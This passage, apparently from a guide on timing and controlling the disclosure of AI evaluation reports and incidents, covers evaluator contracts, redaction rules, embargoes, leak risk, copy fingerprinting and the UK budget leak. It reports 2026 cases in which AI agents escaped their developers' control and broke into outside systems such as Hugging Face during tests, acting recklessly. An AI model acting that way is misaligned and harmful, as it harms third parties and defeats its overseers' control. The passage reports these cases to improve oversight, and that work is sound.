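The law gives the developer another 11 days to notify California, but waiting gains the developer nothing. State officials would probably find out from the hospitals or the newspapers, and would then wonder why New York knew before they did.

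None of these laws sets a time for publishing an account of the incident. But by Friday evening, officials in several governments and staff at many hospitals know about it, and few of them have signed confidentiality agreements. The developer should therefore decide on the first day what hour it will publish, and have a short public statement ready in case the news leaks earlier. Regulation FD doesn't prevent a developer listed on a US stock exchange from sending the confidential notices to governments.

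If the case stays open, an update is due at the AI Office by April 2, four weeks after the first report. If the developer resolves it on April 10, the final report is due by June 9. The public account will probably need correcting as later reports add facts, so it should carry a date and version number.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

An evaluator's contract may determine when its report comes out more than any law does. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But an existing contract seen by Reuters can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The agreements the two companies announced that autumn give evaluators more freedom to publish than that contract, but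 less than the companies' statements called for.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds. METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

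Few evaluators have these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. This gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic decides whether to trust it.

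OpenAI agreed terms with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert human control. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns.

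Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms fit the principles OpenAI set out in September, which included time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

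The individual agreements contain tighter limits. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove most of the evidence. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

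That last restriction is probably the most serious in any of these agreements. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and one of the worst incidents of 2026 involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

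Apollo's terms protect findings better. According to the text quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

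If staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. But OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside investigators, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately, as thezvi reports. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, they may make other employees reluctant to talk.

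Both companies let evaluators describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the pilot. Readers can use these disclosures to discount a conclusion that rests on partial access, but they still won't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

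Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, but they do depend on them for early access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably withdraw. The UK institute nevertheless published its own account of the July incident a day after telling OpenAI about it. This is only one case, but a day's notice lets a developer correct a wrong model name and leaves too little time to negotiate the conclusions.

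### Should the developer read the report first?

An evaluator can make mistakes that only the developer will notice. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An engineer who knows the system could catch some of those errors in an afternoon.

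A developer can also spot sentences that would help an attacker or reveal a training method to a competitor. Reuters reported that the companies worry about this enough to have discussed having their staff observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

A developer's review of an evaluator's report can be fairly harmless. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Sato said it had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. He also said review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight, which suggests that formal oversight would need stricter terms.

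One argument against review is that the developer has an interest in the result. A company preparing to sell shares to the public could save a great deal of money by delaying a bad finding from the week before the sale to the week after, even if it suppressed nothing. The company also decides whether to invite the evaluator back, so an evaluator may soften a report before the company asks for changes.

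When a company asks to remove training details that also bear on a model's risk, an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding the risk.

METR has tried two ways around the problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. It also doesn't tie these reports to product launches, which removes one temptation to delay. But requiring the companies' approval still limits what the public can learn.

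In the other approach, METR judges the developer's redactions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound. Readers can therefore learn whether someone outside the company thought the redactions were justified. This works only if the evaluator is willing to disagree publicly with a company it wants to work with again.

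On balance, developers should see reports shortly before other audiences do and be able to object to particular passages, but release shouldn't require their approval. A right to approve gives the developer control over the conclusion, which is more power than fact-checking and security review require.

### Clauses that stop review becoming a veto

The contract should count the developer's comment period from the first draft and set a date after which the evaluator can publish, even if discussion is still going on. If the developer instead gets 14 days to comment on "each draft", the 14 days restart every time the evaluator corrects errors and sends a new version, so five rounds take ten weeks. Transluce's public summary of its OpenAI terms doesn't include a date after which it can publish regardless.

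The contract should list narrow grounds for redaction. California's list of trade secrets, security and legal duties is a reasonable start. The developer should have to name the passage and the ground for each redaction it requests. "Confidential" and "non-public" are too broad to be useful grounds, since they describe the whole report until it is released.

If a report omits a failed test without marking the omission, readers will assume that the evaluator never ran it. A label such as "removed at the developer's request: security" shows that text was removed and who requested it. A fixed-length label is better than a black bar, because the length of a bar can hint at the missing words.

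A contract can give the evaluator the right to publish if the developer stays silent. Otherwise, the developer can block a report by not answering an email. Under this clause, the developer has to object in writing, and the evaluator can later describe the objection. The clause should never cover working attack code, though, because the people that code could harm are not parties to the contract.

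Someone also has to settle disputes. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee may be independent of management, but it belongs to the organisation under review. A retired judge or technical expert whom both sides choose before the work begins would be a more convincing arbiter.

Under a contract that combines these clauses, the evaluator might send its draft on day 0, and the developer would have until day 10 to object. The chosen expert would rule on any disputed passage by day 15. If the report describes a weakness that the developer hasn't repaired, the developer could delay that part by up to 30 more days. The evaluator would publish everything else on day 15 and the delayed part by day 45.

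If a test accidentally harms an outsider, the contract should also let the evaluator warn the victim and the authorities immediately, without the developer's permission. The evaluator should tell the developer within a day, because the same model may be running in other tests.

### How the 2026 intrusions became public

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems. The companies followed no common disclosure procedure, and their delays varied a good deal.

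In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had published an initial post by August 4. On August 26, OpenAI and two independent research organisations published technical reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The public therefore had the basic news within weeks at most, but waited at least 26 days after the incident for the detailed evidence.

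Publishing the outside reports on the same day as the company's own was a good decision because readers could compare them before either account became the accepted one. The critics objected to the limits on what the outside evaluators could examine. Mother Jones reported that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, questioned how OpenAI had tested and supervised an unreleased model of unknown capability, and how quickly it resumed training after a partial fix.

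California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

Outside testers found two other cases, one of which was the UK institute's incident of July 28. On August 3 the institute told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had taken two of the 19 unauthorised actions (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*). The institute and OpenAI both published the next day. The institute needed time to work out which models had done what, but six days is a long wait for a developer that could have checked whether the model was behaving the same way elsewhere. A one-line warning on July 28 would have taken little effort.

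Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had entered a real website. A configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the name of the test's fictional target matched a real one. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on August 4, after the affected third parties had been notified but while Irregular was still auditing it.

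The same test environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models. When one fault affects several companies, the first to publish effectively announces the problem for all of them, and journalists will ask the others about it. The tester should propose a common release hour, because only the tester knows from the start which companies are affected.

The industry's wider disclosures show no such coordination. Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models in stages between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published later, concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a case that CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google's case became public in September, in The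 Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Staged disclosure let each company report facts as it confirmed them, but for much of the summer it also left outsiders unable to tell whether these were isolated accidents or a common failure in how the industry tests its models.

The new laws may not have required companies to disclose much of this. The break-ins during tests injured nobody, as far as the companies have reported, so they probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident unless a model also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU code would have required a company to report a serious breach to the AI Office within five days, or by August 3 for the incident Irregular reported on July 29. Such a report would be confidential, so the public can't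 check whether OpenAI sent one.

OpenAI said on August 4 that it would set clearer rules for reporting and escalating incidents with its outside testers. Those rules should also ensure that victims, such as the owner of a website that a model has entered, learn of the incident before the developer and the tester agree on wording, and well before either publishes.

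## Giving out advance copies

The owner of a website that a model has entered can learn the essentials by phone, but other people need a copy of the material before the release. An engineer at the developer has to see the test logs to find errors in them, and a translator needs the actual text. Any of these copies could leak, so the publisher should decide who gets one, on what terms and in what form before sending the first.

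### Deciding who needs one

The publisher can ask what each person would do with an advance copy that couldn't wait until the release. An engineer who can catch a mislabelled model has a good reason to receive one, as does an official who must have a warning to hospitals ready by then, but a funder who would like to feel included does not. Publishers can easily overlook the people who produce the document, such as the designer and the web editor, who may have the complete text for days.

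Journalists are the hardest audience to decide on. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) notes that UK government departments have used early briefings to get news out promptly and accurately, since a wrong story can also move markets. But in 2013 an embargoed Budget briefing to the Evening Standard got out early by mistake, and the Treasury stopped giving out anything substantive under embargo. Reporters still need time to read a long system card, so one compromise is to send them the method and background two days early, if those parts are harmless, and the scores at the release hour.

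The publisher then writes a named list. It should contain people, because "the developer's security team" may mean four people in May and forty in June. For an evaluator's report, it might look like this:

| Person | Reason | Part | Form | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the developer | Check the facts | Full report | View-only | 15 |
| Security lead at the developer | Find details that would help attackers | Full report | View-only | 15 |
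| Translator | Translate the public version | Public version | View-only | 3 |
| Web editor | Build the page | Public version | File | 1 |
| Government official | Prepare a warning | Two-page summary | File | 1 |

### Embargo terms

Since an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, the publisher should send the terms first, and the copy only after a written acceptance. The terms can be short:

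> Until 10:00 UTC on Wednesday, June 9, 2027, you will not publish this report, describe it, or show it to anyone who is not on our list, including colleagues. You will not trade or bet on the basis of it, or help anyone else do so. You will not paste it into outside software, such as a chatbot or a translation site. If a law or contract might require you to pass it on, you will tell us before you accept. If you think it has leaked, you will phone this number at once. The embargo lasts until the time above or until we end it, even if parts of the report appear elsewhere. Nothing here stops you from warning someone in immediate danger.

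Reporters will dislike the sentence about parts of the results appearing elsewhere, since it could keep them silent while a rival publishes. The publisher can make it fairer by promising to release everyone from the embargo at the same time if the results leak.

The terms also have to cover anything a recipient produces from the copy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics closely guards its monthly jobs report. White House economic officials receive it the afternoon before publication and sign confidentiality agreements, but they also write a summary for the president, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026). One evening in January 2026, President Trump posted a graphic that included the next morning's figures. "When people give me things, I post them," he told reporters. A White House official told CBS News that the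 disclosure was inadvertent.

Penalties didn't prevent this, although early disclosure can in theory lead to fines or jail. Erica Groshen, who used to run the bureau, said earlier offenders had typically been punished lightly. Withholding future copies is a more practical penalty. A former employee told The American Prospect anonymously that the bureau's acting head had threatened to end the White House's early access. An evaluator can make the same threat to a newspaper, but less easily to the developer that gives it access to models.

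### How risk grows with the list

Suppose each of *n* recipients independently leaks with probability *p*. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 18% for 20 recipients, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI reports, and 1% may be too high for some groups. At 1%, the 114 people who once saw a day's UK labour market figures early would have had a 68% chance of leaking them. Those figures come out monthly, and leaks from two releases in three would have been hard to miss, so the true rate among those officials was presumably lower. At 0.1%, the chance of a leak from 100 people is about 10%.

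The formula also assumes that recipients leak independently, which they don't. If 100 recipients keep their copies on one mail server, and the copies can leak only through a break-in there, a 1% chance of a break-in means a 1% chance of a leak, while the formula would give 63%. However, the break-in would expose every copy.

How tempting a report is to leak also affects everyone on the list. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking a dull report and a 1.9% chance of leaking a sensational one, and half of a publisher's reports are of each kind. The average is still 1%, but with 100 recipients, a dull report leaks about 10% of the time and a sensational one about 85% of the time. A publisher that judges its procedure by how well it kept dull reports secret will be badly overconfident about a sensational one.

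Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 99 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 90% chance, the average is again 1%, but the chance of at least one leak is 91%. Removing that one person would reduce the risk more than removing fifty of the others. A long list may also make people careless, because each knows that suspicion would fall on a hundred others.

Giving recipients less time with a copy also lowers the risk. If each person's 1% risk builds up evenly over five days, then 50 people who hold a copy for one day create the same risk as 10 people who hold it for five, about 10%. The real reduction is probably smaller, since someone who has decided to leak may do it in the first hour. In the list above, the two people at the developer account for 30 of the 35 days that recipients spend with a copy. The evaluator could close their access after they comment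 on day 10, though they will still remember what they read.

### Choosing a form and recording each opening

The strictest form is supervised reading, in which the recipient reads the report in a closed room, with no phone, and can't take a copy away. During the trade talks between the EU and the United States, elected representatives could see the draft texts only under guard in a secure room. They couldn't consult experts or discuss the contents with anyone else, according to Common Dreams (2016). Greenpeace still published roughly two-thirds of the negotiating text. The leak may not have come from the room, since the negotiators presumably had their own copies, which a guarded reading room can't protect. Supervised reading is also a poor way to check a report, because an engineer who can't run a query or ask a colleague will miss errors.

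View-only access lets the recipient read the report on a website that blocks downloading, printing and forwarding. This suits most reviewers. It prevents accidental leaks well, but a recipient can still photograph the screen. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which writes the official forecasts published with the Budget, shares drafts among its own staff through links to its file store. Anyone who is sent a link by mistake can't open the file.

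An ordinary file is the most convenient form of advance copy and the hardest to control. It works well when the document is short and the recipient will hold it for a few hours, or when the recipient has to work on the text. Encryption protects the file in transit, but not after the recipient opens it.

Whatever form the advance copy takes, the publisher should record who opened which version, when, and on what device, and someone should check that record during the embargo. If a translator's account opens the full report at three in the morning, the publisher can close the account and phone the translator. The record also protects people from suspicion if they never opened their copy. It can't show whether a reader photographed the report or told someone about it, so an entry is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove guilt.

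### Marking each copy

The publisher can give every recipient a slightly different text, so that a leaked copy identifies the person who received it. One sentence might use either "however" or "but", and another either "about 40" or "roughly 40". Each two-way choice doubles the number of distinct copies, so seven choices give 2^7 = 128 copies. The publisher numbers the recipients from 0 to 127 and writes each number as seven binary digits, one for each choice, with 0 for the first wording and 1 for the second. Recipient 5 is 0000101, so that copy has the second wording for the fifth and seventh choices and the first wording for the rest. The choices must never change a score or a finding, since recipients would then be checking different results.

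Two recipients who compare copies can defeat this marking scheme. Recipient 3 has the code 0000011 and recipient 5 has 0000101. Their texts differ in two places, so they know where those two marks are and can pick either wording in each. If they choose the second wording both times, the leaked copy carries the code 0000111, which belongs to recipient 7, who was not involved. With all 128 codes in use, a single typing error in a marked place would also point to the wrong person.

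Adding more choices than the numbering needs would reveal simple errors, but identifying members of a group that mixes its copies requires a special kind of code. The mathematician Gábor Tardos published one in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). For each marked place, the publisher secretly draws a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient the second wording with that probability. After a leak, the publisher scores every recipient on the places where the leaked copy has the second wording. If the probability at one such place was 10%, a recipient who had the second wording there gains 3 points and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's wording had no influence on the leaked copy, so their expected score there is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. However the group mixes its copies, its members' combined score tends to rise with the number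 of marked places, until at least one member scores clearly higher than the innocent recipients.

The original code needs 100*c*²*k* marked places, where *c* is the largest group it can withstand, *k* is the natural logarithm of 1/*ε*, rounded up, and *ε* is the chance of accusing a particular innocent person. For 128 recipients, groups of up to two and a total risk of false accusation of at most 1%, *k* is 10 and the publisher needs 4,000 places. Later versions are much shorter but would still need hundreds. A twenty-page report doesn't have room for that many harmless changes of wording, although images or large data files might have room.

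The code also works only if leakers leave the hidden marks intact, and retyping a document may remove them. *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws* explains that Greenpeace retyped a confidential trade text and removed changes that could have given the source away, because it thought someone might have edited the text to identify the source. A language model can now reword a whole report in seconds. A recipient who tells a trader only that the evaluated model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts passes on no marks.

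Marking each copy is still worth the small effort for a short list. Recipients who know their copies are marked will think twice about forwarding them, so the publisher should tell them. If a careless leaker posts a copy, the mark can show whose it was. A thief or a colleague may have taken that copy, though, so the publisher should check the record of openings before accusing anyone.

### The UK Treasury's leak inquiry

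On November 13, 2025, two weeks before the Budget, the Financial Times reported that the government had dropped a plan to raise income tax rates. A Cabinet Office leak inquiry covered everyone in government with access to the information and interviewed more than sixty staff, ministers and advisers, but didn't find the source.

The Treasury already had most of the controls a publisher would think of. It kept each policy in a compartment, open only to officials who worked on it or had to cost it. For the most sensitive material, including the table of Budget decisions and the OBR's forecasts, it limited access to officials on named lists, and it gave some measures code names. The inquiry found that staff had generally followed these rules. It recommended reviewing the size of the compartments and using more technical limits on sharing.

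The Treasury accepted the recommendations in full. It planned to introduce, before the 2026 Budget, a "BUDGET - MARKET SENSITIVE" classification for information on named lists. Software would enforce the label by blocking attachments, restricting printing and downloading, and recording access. Fewer officials would see each sensitive measure, and more measures would get this protection. Press officers and political advisers would have to confirm in writing that they understood what they could not brief.

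These changes should reduce accidents and leave the next inquiry with fewer suspects. They are less likely to stop an official who tells a reporter something in conversation, and the Treasury says that the risk of deliberate disclosure will never be zero. They also make some work harder, because officials who work out how a Budget affects rich and poor households need to see nearly all of it. Similarly, if an evaluator splits a report among reviewers, nobody outside may have read enough of it to notice that two chapters contradict each other.

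### Betting on what's inside

A recipient can also use a copy to bet on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. The stakes used to be too small to worry about, but monthly trading across the industry rose from $1.2 billion to over $20 billion in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*.

In February 2026, Wired first reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over prediction market bets. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, had told staff about the firing earlier that year, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or disclose the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the bets concerned a launch date, a test result or something else.

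Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, searched Polymarket's public records for similar cases and flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets (the accounts that hold a user's money), all linked to OpenAI events, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In one cluster, 13 new wallets bet over $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. The 77 positions are good leads for an investigator but weak evidence about any particular wallet. Insider trading would look like new accounts making one large, well-timed bet, but a search through years of bets will also find some new accounts that were just lucky. The count means little without the number of new wallets that made similar bets and lost.

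The evidence is much more specific in a case against a Google software engineer. On May 27, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed a complaint accusing him of looking up the results of "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches, in an internal tool and then betting on them. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* says he risked about $2.75 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made roughly $1.2 million. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. These are allegations, and he entered no plea at his first court appearance.

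A Google engineer charged with using internal search data had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality rules, and the tool he allegedly used displayed "Google Confidential" in red. Google told The Block that the tool was "available to all employees" (*US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*). If the allegations are true, the label and the certification failed to stop him, and limiting access to a named list of people who needed the data for their work would have kept him out unless he was one of them.

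The paperwork may matter more in court. *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that for wire fraud the prosecutors must show that the information was Google's property. They would probably use witnesses and internal documents to show that Google kept the results secret and would lose readers, advertising revenue and a competitive advantage if they leaked. An evaluator should likewise put its confidentiality rules in writing. But a nonprofit or government institute earns no advertising revenue from a release, so a wire fraud case over its results would probably be harder to win. Commodities fraud doesn't require proof of property, but the bets must count as swaps, a type of financial contract that US regulators oversee.

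Companies were slow to adopt rules on employees' use of prediction markets. In March 2026, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 firms it had contacted had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception. Before it fired the employee, it had changed its policy to ban bets based on confidential information. Seagate's code of conduct of May 1 names Polymarket and Kalshi and bars speculation "where Seagate is the subject", according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. In November, Apple restricted betting by its employees in a filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

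Seagate's ban on betting about the company is easier to enforce than OpenAI's ban on using confidential information, because Seagate only has to prove that an employee placed a bet, without having to prove what the employee knew. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, whose advice Intelligize describes, goes further, suggesting that employees in sensitive roles disclose their accounts on these sites.

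All of these rules bind employees, but most recipients of an advance copy work for someone else, so the embargo terms above mention bets as well as trades. An evaluator should also ban its own staff from betting on any developer it tests. After a suspicious bet, it could offer the exchange its named list. Kalshi already compares bettors' names with lists of paid campaign staff, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), and opened more than 200 investigations in 2025. Polymarket's wallets are pseudonymous, so a list of names would be less useful there.

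### Leaks from early-warning programmes

Some publishers give advance copies to the same outsiders every month. Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products before it releases the fixes, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), so that the companies can protect their customers as soon as attackers start work.

In July 2025, attackers used flaws in Microsoft's document-sharing software, SharePoint, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement. Microsoft had notified its partners about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and saw the first attempted attacks on the day of the last notice, as Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early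 warning system*. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports software flaws, thought a leak from Microsoft's partner notification programme had made the attacks possible, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that a partner leaked the details. Three notices went out in two weeks, so an attack at almost any time in early July would have come within days of one. Researchers had also known of the flaw since May, so others could have found it or heard of it by another route. Microsoft investigated whether a partner was the source but never published its findings. A spokesman told Bloomberg that there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal (2025).

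The programme's history makes the suspicion more plausible. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and exposing a serious flaw in Windows. In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in Exchange, its email software, before a worldwide hacking campaign.

Since 2021, Chinese law has also required companies and researchers who find a flaw to report it to a government ministry within 48 hours. A partner bound by that law may be unable to keep an embargo, even if its staff are honest. A publisher should therefore ask recipients in every country about their legal duties before sending them anything.

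Microsoft changed the programme in July 2025, while the attacks were still news. Partners in countries with such reporting laws would no longer receive code that demonstrates a flaw, only a general written description at the same time as the repair. Microsoft's current rules are slightly looser and give these partners the description six hours before the repair. Partners without such duties get 24 hours' notice once they have a record of good work, and experienced ones can earn five days. Childs had described first notices going out two weeks before the repair.

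Partners must also show that they use what they receive. They send Microsoft a report 10 days after each monthly release and another after 30 days, which lists the flaws they have built protections against. Microsoft can suspend or expel those that fall short. An AI publisher that regularly briefs the same agencies or security firms could require similar reports and drop recipients who never act on what they get. It should be more careful about copying the six hours, since an attacker with a language model may now need less time to write working code.

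## How results are found before the release hour

Outsiders may find unreleased results on a publisher's website, even if the publisher vets everyone who receives an advance copy. On November 26, 2025, people guessed the web address of the Office for Budget Responsibility's budget forecast and downloaded it about an hour before Rachel Reeves, the UK's finance minister, began to present the Budget. The National Cyber Security Centre later analysed the server logs, so the public knows far more about this leak than about similar ones at AI companies.

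### A guessable address and a changed setting

The OBR publishes its *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* as a PDF, normally twice a year. The file's name ended in "March_2025" in March and "November_2025" in November, and was otherwise the same. Anyone who had the March name could work out the November one by changing the month.

OBR staff knew about the pattern. According to the first inquiry into the leak, quoted in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*, they assumed that WordPress, the site's content management system, would block access to the file even if someone guessed its address. WordPress can hide a scheduled page from anyone who hasn't logged in, but the OBR handled its files with a plugin called Download Monitor, which created a link that bypassed the login.

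In its normal setup, the plugin handles every download itself, can refuse requests outside a set time window, and never reveals the file's real address. The NCSC's *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* explains that readers then have to save a PDF before they can read it. A setting called "Redirect to file" avoids this by sending readers straight to the file, but the plugin's documentation warned that the setting exposes the real address and lets people bypass the plugin. Someone had switched it on anyway, which also meant making the upload folder readable by anyone on the internet.

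No surviving log records who changed the setting or when, though the OBR was using the plugin by January 2023. The NCSC thinks the aim may have been to make PDFs easier to read or to help the site cope with heavy traffic. Both are sensible reasons, and whoever made the change may never have considered it a security decision.

### Twenty hours of failed requests

The first request for the November forecast came at 15:22 on November 25, before the file was online. Over the next 20 hours, another 534 requests came from ten IP addresses, and all of them failed.

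The NCSC thinks it highly likely that an automated program made 520 of the requests. These came from four addresses at one internet provider and all carried the same unusual user agent, the text a browser or other program uses to identify itself. The program started at 16:24 and ran for roughly 607 minutes, not counting two pauses of about five hours overnight and nearly four hours the next morning. It made a request every 60 to 90 seconds, or about every 70 seconds on average.

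The OBR's web developer began uploading documents at about 11:30 on November 26, two hours before they were due out. At 11:35:17 one of the program's four addresses received the complete forecast. A program that checks every 70 seconds will find a new file after 35 seconds on average, so uploading the file at an unexpected time that morning would have made little difference.

Reuters sent its first alert at 11:41, reporting that the Budget's tax rises would bring in £26.1 billion by 2029–30. A screenshot published by the BBC (2025) shows a Reuters alert received at 11:40, so the official time of 11:41 may be a minute late.

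The logs don't show who ran the program. HM Treasury's working hypothesis was that all 520 requests came from the same person or organisation, or from linked ones. Reuters published first, but that doesn't prove that it ran the program. The other 14 failed requests carried different user agents, so other people probably had the same idea.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Full downloads so far |
|---|---|---|
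| Nov 25, 15:22:06 | First failed request | 0 |
| Nov 25, 16:24:10 | The automated program starts | 0 |
| Nov 26, 11:35:17 | First full download | 1 |
| 11:41 | First Reuters alert | 13, including two link previews |
| 12:00:54 | The OBR switches on a password | No count |
| 12:07:15 | The developer renames the file | 20,547 |
| 12:34 | The chancellor starts speaking | No count |
| 13:00 | She is still speaking | 22,288 |
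| 13:38 | She finishes, and the OBR publishes officially | 22,347 |
| 16:16:20 | Last download of a stored copy | 22,416 |

For about six minutes, perhaps ten people had the whole forecast while everyone else had nothing. This was the most unfair part of the leak, although it accounts for almost none of the downloads. People downloaded the file more than 20,000 times in the next 26 minutes, but access became more equal because anyone following the news could now look for it. BBC journalists found it by guessing the address themselves. The number of downloads is therefore a poor measure of how unfair the leak was at each stage.

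### Why renaming the file didn't remove it

At 11:43 a journalist told the OBR that Reuters was publishing the figures. By 11:53 OBR staff and the developer were trying to take down the PDF or the entire site, but the site was so overloaded that they struggled to do either. They added a password at 12:00:54 and renamed the file about six minutes later.

Neither step reached the copies on the delivery network. The OBR rents its website from WP Engine, a US company, which uses Cloudflare's network to serve its customers' pages. The process goes like this:

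1. A reader asks for the forecast, and the request goes to a nearby Cloudflare server.
2. If that server has no copy, it fetches one from the origin server, passes it on and stores it.
3. When the next reader asks, the Cloudflare server sends the stored copy. It checks with the origin server only from time to time, because checking for every reader would slow things down and could overload the origin.

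The password and the new name took effect only on the origin server. A Cloudflare server that already had a copy of the forecast could keep sending it until the server next checked with the origin.

The OBR tried to clear the stored copies at 12:02 and again at 12:08, but it used WP Engine's control panel, which didn't clear Cloudflare's worldwide network. A direct customer of Cloudflare could have deleted the file from every server at once, but the OBR's contract was with WP Engine.

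Renaming the file still limited downloads. The NCSC says that from 12:08 fewer than ten requests a minute succeeded. In the busiest minute, 12:24, four of 7,173 requests succeeded. At fewer than ten a minute, there could have been no more than about 520 downloads between 12:08 and 13:00, but there were 1,741 between the renaming and 13:00. If the NCSC's rate is right, at least 1,200 people or programs got the file in the first minute after the developer renamed it.

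The last stored copy was still available at 16:16:20, more than four hours after the renaming. This hardly mattered, because the OBR had officially published the forecast by then. But if the file had described a way around a model's safeguards, the delay would have been serious, because an attacker whose request failed could have kept trying, perhaps through servers in other countries, until one of them sent a copy.

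### Why the first count was 43

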